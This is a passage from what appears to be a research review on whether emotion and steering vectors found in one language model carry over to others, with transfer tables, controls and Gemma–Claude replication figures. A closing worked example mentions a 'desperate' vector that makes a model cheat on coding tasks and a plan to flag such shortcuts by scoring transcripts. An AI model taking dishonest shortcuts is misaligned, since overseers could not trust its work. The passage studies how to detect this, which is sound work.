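v = 0.82 (m_abstain − m_right) + 0.18 (m_wrong − m_right)

where each m is the average activation for questions with that outcome. The name "unknown" suggests a direction for not having the answer, but the vector mostly separates questions the model will decline from questions it will get right. Another model that guesses more often would get a different mixture from the same questions and the same formula.

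The steering results fit this interpretation. Steering the models towards "unknown" raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on wrong answers that they seldom repeated when sampled again, but by only 2 to 5 points on wrong answers that they gave nearly every time. A vector computed only from wrong and right answers would help separate error from abstention, but Sadeghi and Becker did not test one.

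The questions that each model could answer overlapped only moderately (Cohen's kappa was 0.56 to 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement). "Unknown" probes moved from one model to another still kept 89 to 96 per cent of the performance of the receiving model's own probe. This may be because the questions differ in how obscure their subjects are, so a probe that only detected obscure subjects could do well in all three models.

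Steering transferred less well, and the results look even weaker when compared with the effect of a random direction. The table shows how many percentage points abstention rose on the wrong answers that the receiving model seldom repeated. The last column divides the carried vector's effect by the effect of the receiving model's own vector, after subtracting the effect of a random direction from each.

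| Transfer | Carried vector | Own vector | Random direction | Share kept | Share kept beyond random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 12.0 | 30.1 | 9 | 40% | 14% |
| Llama to Gemma | 10.4 | 18.3 | 1 | 57% | 54% |
| Qwen to Llama | 13.2 | 44.4 | 7 | 30% | 17% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 7.3 | 18.3 | 1 | 40% | 36% |
| Gemma to Llama | 14.4 | 44.4 | 7 | 32% | 20% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 23.9 | 30.1 | 9 | 79% | 71% |

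Llama's vector seems to keep 40 per cent of its effect in Qwen, but a random vector of the same size has three-quarters as much effect. The last column is approximate because the baseline uses only one random direction per model.

### A rotation tested on new words

Murphy and Brostow asked whether a map between models needs to stretch at all. For every word, they used derivatives of the model's output to compute a vector at a chosen layer. This vector is the direction in which a small push most raises the model's score for that word, at that position or later, averaged over many passages. Their maps therefore connect two lists of word vectors rather than two sets of activations on shared texts.

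They fitted maps on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others with different stems, so that a map fitted on "dog" would not get credit for "dogs". The test covered 56 ordered pairs drawn from 17 language models in five families. Steering a model towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". Murphy and Brostow therefore recorded how the carried vector changed the probabilities of 2,499 other words, and correlated these changes with the ones that the receiving model's own vector caused:

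| Map | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Linear map between unembedding vectors | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled word pairs | 0.00 or less | 0.00 or less |

The shuffled row shows that the correlations in the other rows don't come from flexibility alone. Its rotation had the same freedom and used the same vectors, but with the wrong words matched up.

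The unembedding map is related to Lee and colleagues' method, although they transferred vectors made from activations. The map did worse than vectors computed at the layer being tested, and the gap was larger in earlier layers. Between a fifth and a third of the way through the models, the map gave correlations of 0.44 to 0.48, compared with 0.85 to 0.86 for vectors computed at those layers. Unembedding vectors are probably a poor basis for a map that has to work early in a model.

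Murphy and Brostow summarise the table by saying that a rotation recovers 92 per cent of what the best linear map achieves. Readers could easily mistake this for 92 per cent of the effect of the receiving model's own vector, which can be much larger. In another experiment, they carried word vectors from language models into image classifiers that had never been trained on text. The rotation raised the intended class's score by 3.10 on a logarithmic scale. This was 84 per cent of the 3.68 achieved by ridge regression, the best linear map, but only 23 per cent of the 13.5 achieved by the classifier's own vector.

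Transfer worked better into Qwen3-VL-2B, which learned from images and text together. Murphy and Brostow showed it pictures made of two photos side by side and added a vector from another model, such as "elephant" minus "dog", to one half. In 92 per cent of tests, Qwen3-VL-2B reported the new object in that half and nowhere else. Its own vectors achieved this in 100 per cent of tests, and vectors transferred with a shuffled rotation in none. The words for these objects were not used to fit the rotation.

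Murphy and Brostow offer a partial explanation for why a rotation works so well for mapping vectors between models. Before each layer reads the residual stream, a transformer rescales the activation to a standard size. The later weights can compensate for a rotation of the whole space, but not for a stretch along some directions, because stretching would change the rescaling. The angles between word vectors are therefore a real property of each model. This doesn't explain why two separately trained models should have similar angles. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that the models learn the same relations between concepts from the same world, but they leave testing this to others.

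### Controls and what they can establish

Most of the controls needed to test a transfer claim have already come up. If the receiving model's own vector works, it serves as a ceiling for the transferred one. A random vector of the same size shows what effect any change of that size would have, and concepts left out when fitting the map show whether it generalises.

A map fitted on shuffled pairs is a useful comparison only when tested on new texts. If there are fewer pairs than entries per activation, a map fitted without a regularization penalty can fit even mismatched pairs perfectly, as a linear probe can with shuffled labels. So a small error on the texts used for fitting doesn't show that the map has captured a real relationship between the two models' activations.

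The source probe also has to work in its own model. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) shows why, though it tested transfer between languages within one model. Rahbar trained a probe in each of 17 languages to recognise grammatical sentences, then applied it to the other 16. Transfer was worse between less similar languages (r = −0.66). But four of the probes did no better than guessing in their own language, and those languages were among the five least like the others. Excluding them weakened the correlation to −0.47, but it also narrowed the range of differences between languages, so Rahbar couldn't tell how much of the original pattern came from bad probes.

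Rahbar's study also shows that treating pairs as independent evidence can mislead. Its 17 languages make 272 ordered pairs, and a steering trend that looked significant across those pairs (p = 0.0006) was not significant when the test treated the languages as the units (p = 0.155). The same caution applies to 56 pairs drawn from 17 models, and even more to six pairs drawn from three.

Fitting can also create a resemblance that wasn't there. In a second experiment, Rahbar trained language models to arrange 627 sentences as they were arranged in brain scans of people reading them. The similarity between models and scans, measured by CKA on those same sentences, rose from 0.10 to 0.34. Training on scans shuffled between sentences still raised it to as much as 0.31.

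Transfer maps can add structure in a similar way, even when researchers fit them on neutral text. Sadeghi and Becker used their transferred steering vectors as probes and found that a vector's accuracy followed that of the receiving model's own vector (r = 0.95), even when that meant doing much better or worse than in the source model. The map had learned how the receiving model's activations tend to vary, and this shaped the vectors it produced. Most of the correlation comes from the contrast between Gemma and the other two models, but the result is still a good reason not to treat a transferred vector's resemblance to the receiving model's own vector as proof that the source model had the same one.

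A transfer that passes all these controls shows that the second model has a direction that does the same job as the source model's, and that a map fitted without data on the concept can find it. Any conclusion about the second model's ordinary behaviour needs separate evidence, as does the claim that either direction represents the intended concept. A fear probe that actually detects short sentences can transfer well if the second model also represents sentence length, so the texts used to test a transferred probe still have to separate fear from sentence length.

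## Deciding what a finding in one model says about another

A fear vector that still works after a move between models doesn't show that the two models use fear in the same way. When researchers conclude that emotion representations "generalise", they could mean any of four things:

| Claim about models A and B | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Both distinguish the concept | A probe made separately for each model works on new texts and passes checks for confounds |
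| Both relate the concepts alike | The same pairs of concepts are close together in both, more than shuffled names or the words in the texts would explain |
| A direction from A works in B | A map fitted without data on the concept carries the direction, which then does nearly as well as B's own and much better than a random one |
| The representation has the same role in behaviour | Adding it and removing it change the same behaviour in both models, at strengths that occur without intervention |

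The claims get harder to establish from top to bottom, but the order isn't strict. A deception vector could work in two models that arrange other concepts differently. Two models could both place "desperate" next to "panicked" while only one cheats more when it represents desperation.

One of Murphy and Brostow's results shows how much the last two claims can differ. When two models were each steered towards a word with their own vector, the resulting changes in the probabilities of other words had a correlation of only about 0.45 between the models. A vector carried from one model to the other still worked, but its effects were like those of the receiving model's own vector, with a correlation of over 0.7.

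### How closely Gemma matches Claude

Hollowell's replication kept every disclosed step of the Claude emotion study and changed the subject model to Gemma 2 27B. Hollowell listed in advance what would count as failure, such as axes that matched human ratings no better than shuffled labels, but set no numerical thresholds. These are the main figures:

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
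| Variance in the leading component | about 27% | 26.7% |
| Correlation of leading component with valence | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Correlation of second component with arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Hollowell regards the match in variance as one of the strongest numerical agreements. The match is less impressive when compared with Gemma's other layers, since the leading component accounted for 43 per cent of the variance at layer 10. The share also measures only how much of the vectors' variance lies along one axis, so two models could have the same share even if their axes mean different things.

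The valence correlations for Gemma and Claude could differ by chance. With 45 rated emotions, the 95 per cent interval for Gemma's correlation runs from 0.54 to 0.85, which includes Claude's 0.81. A paired test would be more sensitive, because both correlations use the same emotions and an oddly rated emotion tends to affect both, but it would require Claude's exact position for each emotion, which Anthropic has not published.

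Both studies also sorted the 171 emotions into ten families with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors from a random starting point. Hollowell compared the groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. Over 50 runs, Gemma's families scored an average of 0.66 against Claude's. Two runs on Gemma scored 0.69 against each other, so the match with Claude is about as good as the method allows.

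Because of that ceiling, the families are better evidence of a shared arrangement than the variance figure is. But much of the match could still come from vocabulary, because families made from Gemma's static token embeddings score 0.48 against the one Gemma grouping that Hollowell reports in full, compared with 0.55 for Claude's families.

These results support the claims that both models distinguish the emotions and relate them to one another in broadly similar ways. They don't test the other two claims, which would require steering experiments on Gemma and access to Claude's activations.

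### Why arousal does not count as replicated

Arousal has the closest match in the table, but Hollowell does not count it as replicated. Hollowell also requires an axis to hold up at different depths and with different numbers of emotions, and arousal does neither.

The correlation between Gemma's second component and arousal changed sign several times in the early and middle layers. With the same sign convention at every layer, it was −0.28 at layer 10, 0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26. It was reliably positive only from layer 27 onwards, which includes layer 31, the layer in the table.

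The number of emotions matters because principal components depend on which vectors are in the set. At layer 31, the second component accounts for 13.4 per cent of the variance and the third for 11.6. Leaving out a few very excited or very calm emotions can reduce the variance along the arousal direction until another direction has more. Arousal then moves to the third component, or is split between the two, even though the remaining vectors are the same.

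Sun and colleagues, using 27 emotions, reported in 2026 that no single component captured arousal in three other models, so Hollowell tested the effect of using fewer emotions on Gemma. With random sets of 27, arousal shifted away from Gemma's second component in about two-thirds of the sets, and its median correlation with that component fell from 0.67 to 0.43. A fit combining several components reached 0.89, close to the 0.87 that Sun and colleagues found the same way. Two studies could therefore have disagreed about whether models have an arousal axis just because one used a longer list of words.

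Claude might fail this test too, because Sofroniew and colleagues also describe arousal in Claude as a mixture of the second and third components that varies by layer. Gemma's failure therefore doesn't show that the two models differ. It is safer to conclude that both models represent arousal in a space of a few dimensions. The claim that arousal is "the second axis" is too specific to carry over from one model to the other.

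### Six checkpoints reading the same text

Claude and Gemma 2 27B come from different model families and different developers. They are also at different training stages, because Gemma 2 27B is a base model and Claude has had further training as an assistant. If these differences change a correlation by f, d and t, and the newly generated stories change it by s, the comparison measures only

f + d + t + s

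One number can't determine four unknowns. Hollowell therefore reports the differences between the models without attributing them to any one cause.

Changing fewer things at once helps. In October 2026, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* applied the same method to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes. All six checkpoints (saved versions of a model) read the same 205,200 stories. These are the results about two-thirds of the way through each network, with Claude's for reference:

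| Model | Variance in leading component | Valence correlation | Arousal correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 31.6% | 0.711 | 0.499 |
| 2B tuned | 31.9% | 0.764 | 0.363 |
| 9B base | 29.8% | 0.715 | 0.577 |
| 9B tuned | 29.2% | 0.777 | 0.554 |
| 27B base | 26.7% | 0.720 | 0.668 |
| 27B tuned | 27.3% | 0.772 | 0.578 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 27% | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The comparison isolates instruction tuning well, because the two versions at each size share their earlier training. Tuning raised the valence correlation by an average of 0.056 and lowered the arousal correlation by 0.083. Both changes are smaller than 0.15, the minimum Hollowell had set in advance for a change to count. But the valence correlation rose and the arousal correlation fell at all three sizes, and a later analysis that allowed for the shared ratings gave intervals that exclude zero (0.030 to 0.091 for valence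 and −0.129 to −0.045 for arousal). Tuning therefore probably changes the geometry, but only slightly.

This also changes the comparison with Claude. The tuned 27B model is the fairer one to compare, and it is closer to Claude than the base model is on valence but further away on arousal. The near-perfect match between 0.67 and 0.66 was probably partly luck.

The effect of size is harder to isolate because Google trained the 27B model from scratch but the two smaller ones by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a larger model's predictions. The leading component's share fell by about five percentage points from 2B to 27B, although Hollowell had predicted a small rise. Part of that fall occurred between the 2B and 9B models, which were both distilled, so the training method can't explain all of it. A simple classifier could tell the 171 emotions apart about equally well at every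 size, so the larger models don't seem to represent them less distinctly.

The apparent growth in arousal is much less secure, because almost all of it depends on how one layer number was rounded. In the base models it rose from 0.499 at 2B to 0.668 at 27B. The 2B figure comes from layer 17, since two-thirds of the way through that model's 26 layers is 17.33, which was rounded down. Layer 18 gives 0.656.

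Another detail did not carry over even within the family. Hollowell scored all 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary against each emotion vector and recorded the rank of the emotion's own word. In the four smaller checkpoints, the median word ranked in the top 5,100 after the first layer. In both 27B checkpoints, it started near the middle of the ranking and first entered the top 10,000 at layer 23 of 46. Someone who had studied only the 27B model might have wrongly expected emotion words to become readable only halfway through the smaller models. Size and distillation could each explain the difference.

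### Claude before and after post-training

Sofroniew and colleagues made a similar comparison within Claude. They used the emotion vectors from the finished model to read activations in both that model and its base version, at the colon after "Assistant". Hollowell reports that the two models' readings correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones. The changes caused by training were consistent across contexts (r = 0.90).

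Because family, developer and pretraining are the same in both versions, this is good evidence that much of Claude's response to the prompts existed before it became an assistant. But using one set of vectors for both versions assumes that training did not change the directions. Suppose fear lies along (1, 0) in the base model and (0.6, 0.8) in the finished one, and a prompt produces fear of strength 5 in both. The finished model's vector gives a score of 5 on the finished model's activation, (3, 4), but only 3 on the base model's, (5, 0). Training would appear to have strengthened the fear when it had only changed its direction.

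The study of six Gemma checkpoints avoided this assumption by making separate vectors for each version. Its tables of pairwise similarities between emotions agreed at 0.99 or above for every base and tuned pair. Hollowell also ran a variant of the Claude test, applying each tuned model's vectors to both versions as they processed 500 neutral dialogues. The two versions' readings correlated at 0.997 or above at every size.

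That figure is high mostly because each model's activations share a large average component, which tuning hardly changes. After Hollowell subtracted the average, the correlations were 0.83 at 2B, 0.95 at 27B and −0.12 at 9B. A few highly variable entries caused the low correlation at 9B, and leaving out 21 of them raised it to 0.96. Claude's 0.83 is therefore hard to interpret as a measure of how much survived training. It also can't be compared directly with the Gemma figures, because the prompts and token positions differed.

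The changes tuning made were less consistent between models than what it preserved. Changes in the emotion readings correlated at 0.54 between the 2B and 9B models, but only at 0.23 between the 2B and 27B models. Their correlations with the changes in Claude were −0.24 for the 2B model, 0.23 for the 9B and 0.03 for the 27B. For example, "reflective" was among the emotions that rose most in Claude and among those that fell most in the largest Gemma.

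A stable geometry also doesn't guarantee stable behaviour. Hollowell cites a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues in which the base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo were similarly prone to expressing distress, but instruction tuning made Gemma more prone to it. That study used Gemma 3 rather than Gemma 2, so the two results don't describe the same models, but they are still a reason to measure behaviour after tuning even when the emotion vectors have barely changed.

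### Four explanations for agreement

The most ambitious explanation is that models develop the same structure because they learn about the same world. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic representation hypothesis. As Murphy and Brostow summarize it, larger networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. If this is right, an emotion geometry found in several capable models should also appear in other capable models.

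Critics question how much models converge. When Gröger and colleagues compared vision and language models, the trend in nearest-neighbour agreement survived a correction for chance better than the trend in overall similarity, though Shi and colleagues dispute the correction. If models converge only on neighbours, "afraid" should be close to "scared" in a new model, but we could infer little about how emotions are arranged overall.

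Murphy and Brostow's own results also limit the hypothesis. They compared word vectors in 23 language models from five families, using a version of CKA that gives unrelated data an average score of zero. Agreement between families rose with model size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off.

The image classifiers had never seen text, so they provide evidence that vectors can carry over between models without shared text. But about two-thirds of a carried vector's effect also went to related classes, so much of what carried over was the general category. People had also chosen and labelled the classes. By the same kind of measure, vision models that had learned without labels matched language models less well than versions with randomised layers did. Tests on photographs of things like elephants also can't show whether models would independently arrive at the same distinction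 between "wistful" and "nostalgic".

Overlapping training data could explain the similarities between models with fewer assumptions. Language models are trained on much of the same web text, so they could learn the same stereotypes about emotions without learning anything about emotions themselves. None of the comparisons above rules this out, because none uses models trained on separate collections of text.

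Word statistics could also produce agreement, since any large collection of English puts "trembling" near "afraid". Murphy and Brostow tested this for their word vectors. Agreement between families averaged 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.64 for the fixed unembedding vectors alone. It was still 0.72 after they removed what word co-occurrence statistics could predict. Simple word statistics therefore can't explain most of the agreement, though models could be learning more complicated patterns from the same text. The test also used single words, whereas emotion vectors are averages over stories.

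For stories, the words themselves explain much more. In the comparison of Gemma checkpoints, Hollowell fitted a rotation between two models using most of the emotions. Under that rotation, each remaining emotion's vector was nearly always closest to the vector for the same emotion in the second model. In a harder version, the two models' vectors came from stories on different topics, and 87 to 92 per cent of the emotions still matched. But word counts from the two sets of stories, without any language model, matched about 88 per cent of the emotions.

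The rotations worked perfectly on vectors made from static embeddings, but this says little about what the models have learned. The Gemma models split text into the same tokens, so for every emotion e, each model's vector is (before cleaning)

v_e = Σ f_e(t) E(t)

where f_e(t) is how much more often token t appears in stories about e than in the average story, and E(t) is the model's embedding for that token. The frequencies are the same for every model. Even tables of random embeddings would give similar vectors to emotions whose stories use similar words.

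The fourth explanation is that all the models processed stories from the same generator. The earlier results with two generators showed that the choice of generator can matter, at least for arousal.

### A test that would separate them

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results:

| Reason for the agreement | Models read stories by different generators | Models learned from separate text | Word counts do as well |
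|---|---|---|---|
| The generator's habits | Agreement falls | Agreement stays | Only with one generator |
| Overlapping training data | Agreement stays | Agreement falls | No |
| General word statistics | Agreement stays | Agreement stays | Yes |
| A shared structure of emotion | Agreement stays | Agreement stays | No |

Hollowell proposes an experiment that would fill in the first column. Researchers would repeat the comparison of sizes and training stages in a second model family and fit maps between the two families. In each family, at least one pair of models would be run on both the Claude stories and stories by another generator. If agreement fell only when the generator changed, the stories would be the cause, whereas a drop only between families would be due to the models.

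The second column requires training models from scratch on separate collections of text, which is realistic only for small models. The collections would have to differ in their sources as well as their documents, or copies of the same stories could end up in both. The word-count baseline would still be necessary, because two collections of English share most of their word statistics even if they have no documents in common.

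More than one explanation can also be true. Word statistics might explain the division between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, while the generator's habits determine the strength of arousal. Researchers should therefore run the test separately for each property they want to generalise.

### Related models are not independent cases

The six Gemma checkpoints share training data, a tokenizer and a lineage, so anything peculiar to Gemma 2 could appear in all of them. Distillation makes this more likely, because a model trained to imitate another's predictions can also learn the associations behind them. The six results therefore count as fewer than six independent confirmations of the Claude result.

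A standard formula gives a sense of how much this matters. If the results from n models vary equally and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. With six models and ρ = 0.9, that is 6/5.5, or about 1.1. Nobody has measured ρ for emotion geometry, but even at 0.5 the six would be worth only 1.7 independent models. No number of further Gemma checkpoints could raise that above 2.

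Models from different companies are more independent than models from the same family, though not completely. A finding that holds in three unrelated families is therefore better evidence of generality than one that holds in twenty checkpoints from a single family. Related models are more useful for finding causes because they differ in fewer ways, which is why comparing the Gemma pairs could isolate the effect of tuning.

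### A worked decision

Suppose a company uses a closed model to write software and worries that the model will take dishonest shortcuts when a task is going badly. Researchers have found a "desperate" vector in an open model, and adding it to that model's activations makes the model cheat more often on coding tasks. The company can send text to the closed model and read its replies, but can't see or change its activations. How much of the finding can the company apply?

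The company can still test a weak form of the claim that both models distinguish desperation. It can give the closed model carefully matched stories that never name the emotion and ask which character is desperate. If the model answers correctly more often than chance, its activations must differ between the stories, because it computes its answers from those activations. This wouldn't show that a linear probe could detect the difference, or that the model represents desperation when it isn't asked about it.

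It is reasonable to expect, though not established, that the two models relate emotions alike, because Claude, Gemma and five of the six small model families that Jeong compared all have broadly similar geometries. For example, the closed model probably puts "desperate" near "panicked" and far from "content". This similarity doesn't justify expecting the same second axis, the same boundaries between families of emotions or the same best layer. Asking the closed model to rate how similar the emotions are wouldn't show whether its geometry is similar, because its ratings could come from text about emotion words in its training data.

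The company has to drop the claim that the open model's direction works in the closed one. Without access to the closed model's activations, it can't fit a map between the models, add the vector or compare its effect with that of a random vector. Successful transfers among open models would make the claim more plausible but would not test it in the closed model.

The claim about behaviour also fails, but the company can test the behaviour directly. It can give the closed model the same coding tasks with and without repeated failures and a tight deadline, and count the dishonest shortcuts. If pressure increases them, the company has found a problem it needs to address. The cause might be a representation of desperation or urgency, or something else.

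The company could also run the open model over the closed model's transcripts, score each passage with the vector, and flag passages for review. The scores would describe how the open model represents the text, not the state of the closed model when it wrote the text. The company would have to check the scores against transcripts with known shortcuts, and would still miss any pressure that doesn't show in the writing.

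To learn more than this, the company needs the developer's help, but it may not need access to the activations. The developer could test whether emotions are related in the same way in both models by running the open researchers' stories through the closed model and publishing only the 14,535 cosine similarities between its 171 emotion vectors. Testing whether desperation has the same role in both would also require the developer to make a "desperate" vector from the closed model's activations, then add it and remove it during the company's coding tasks.
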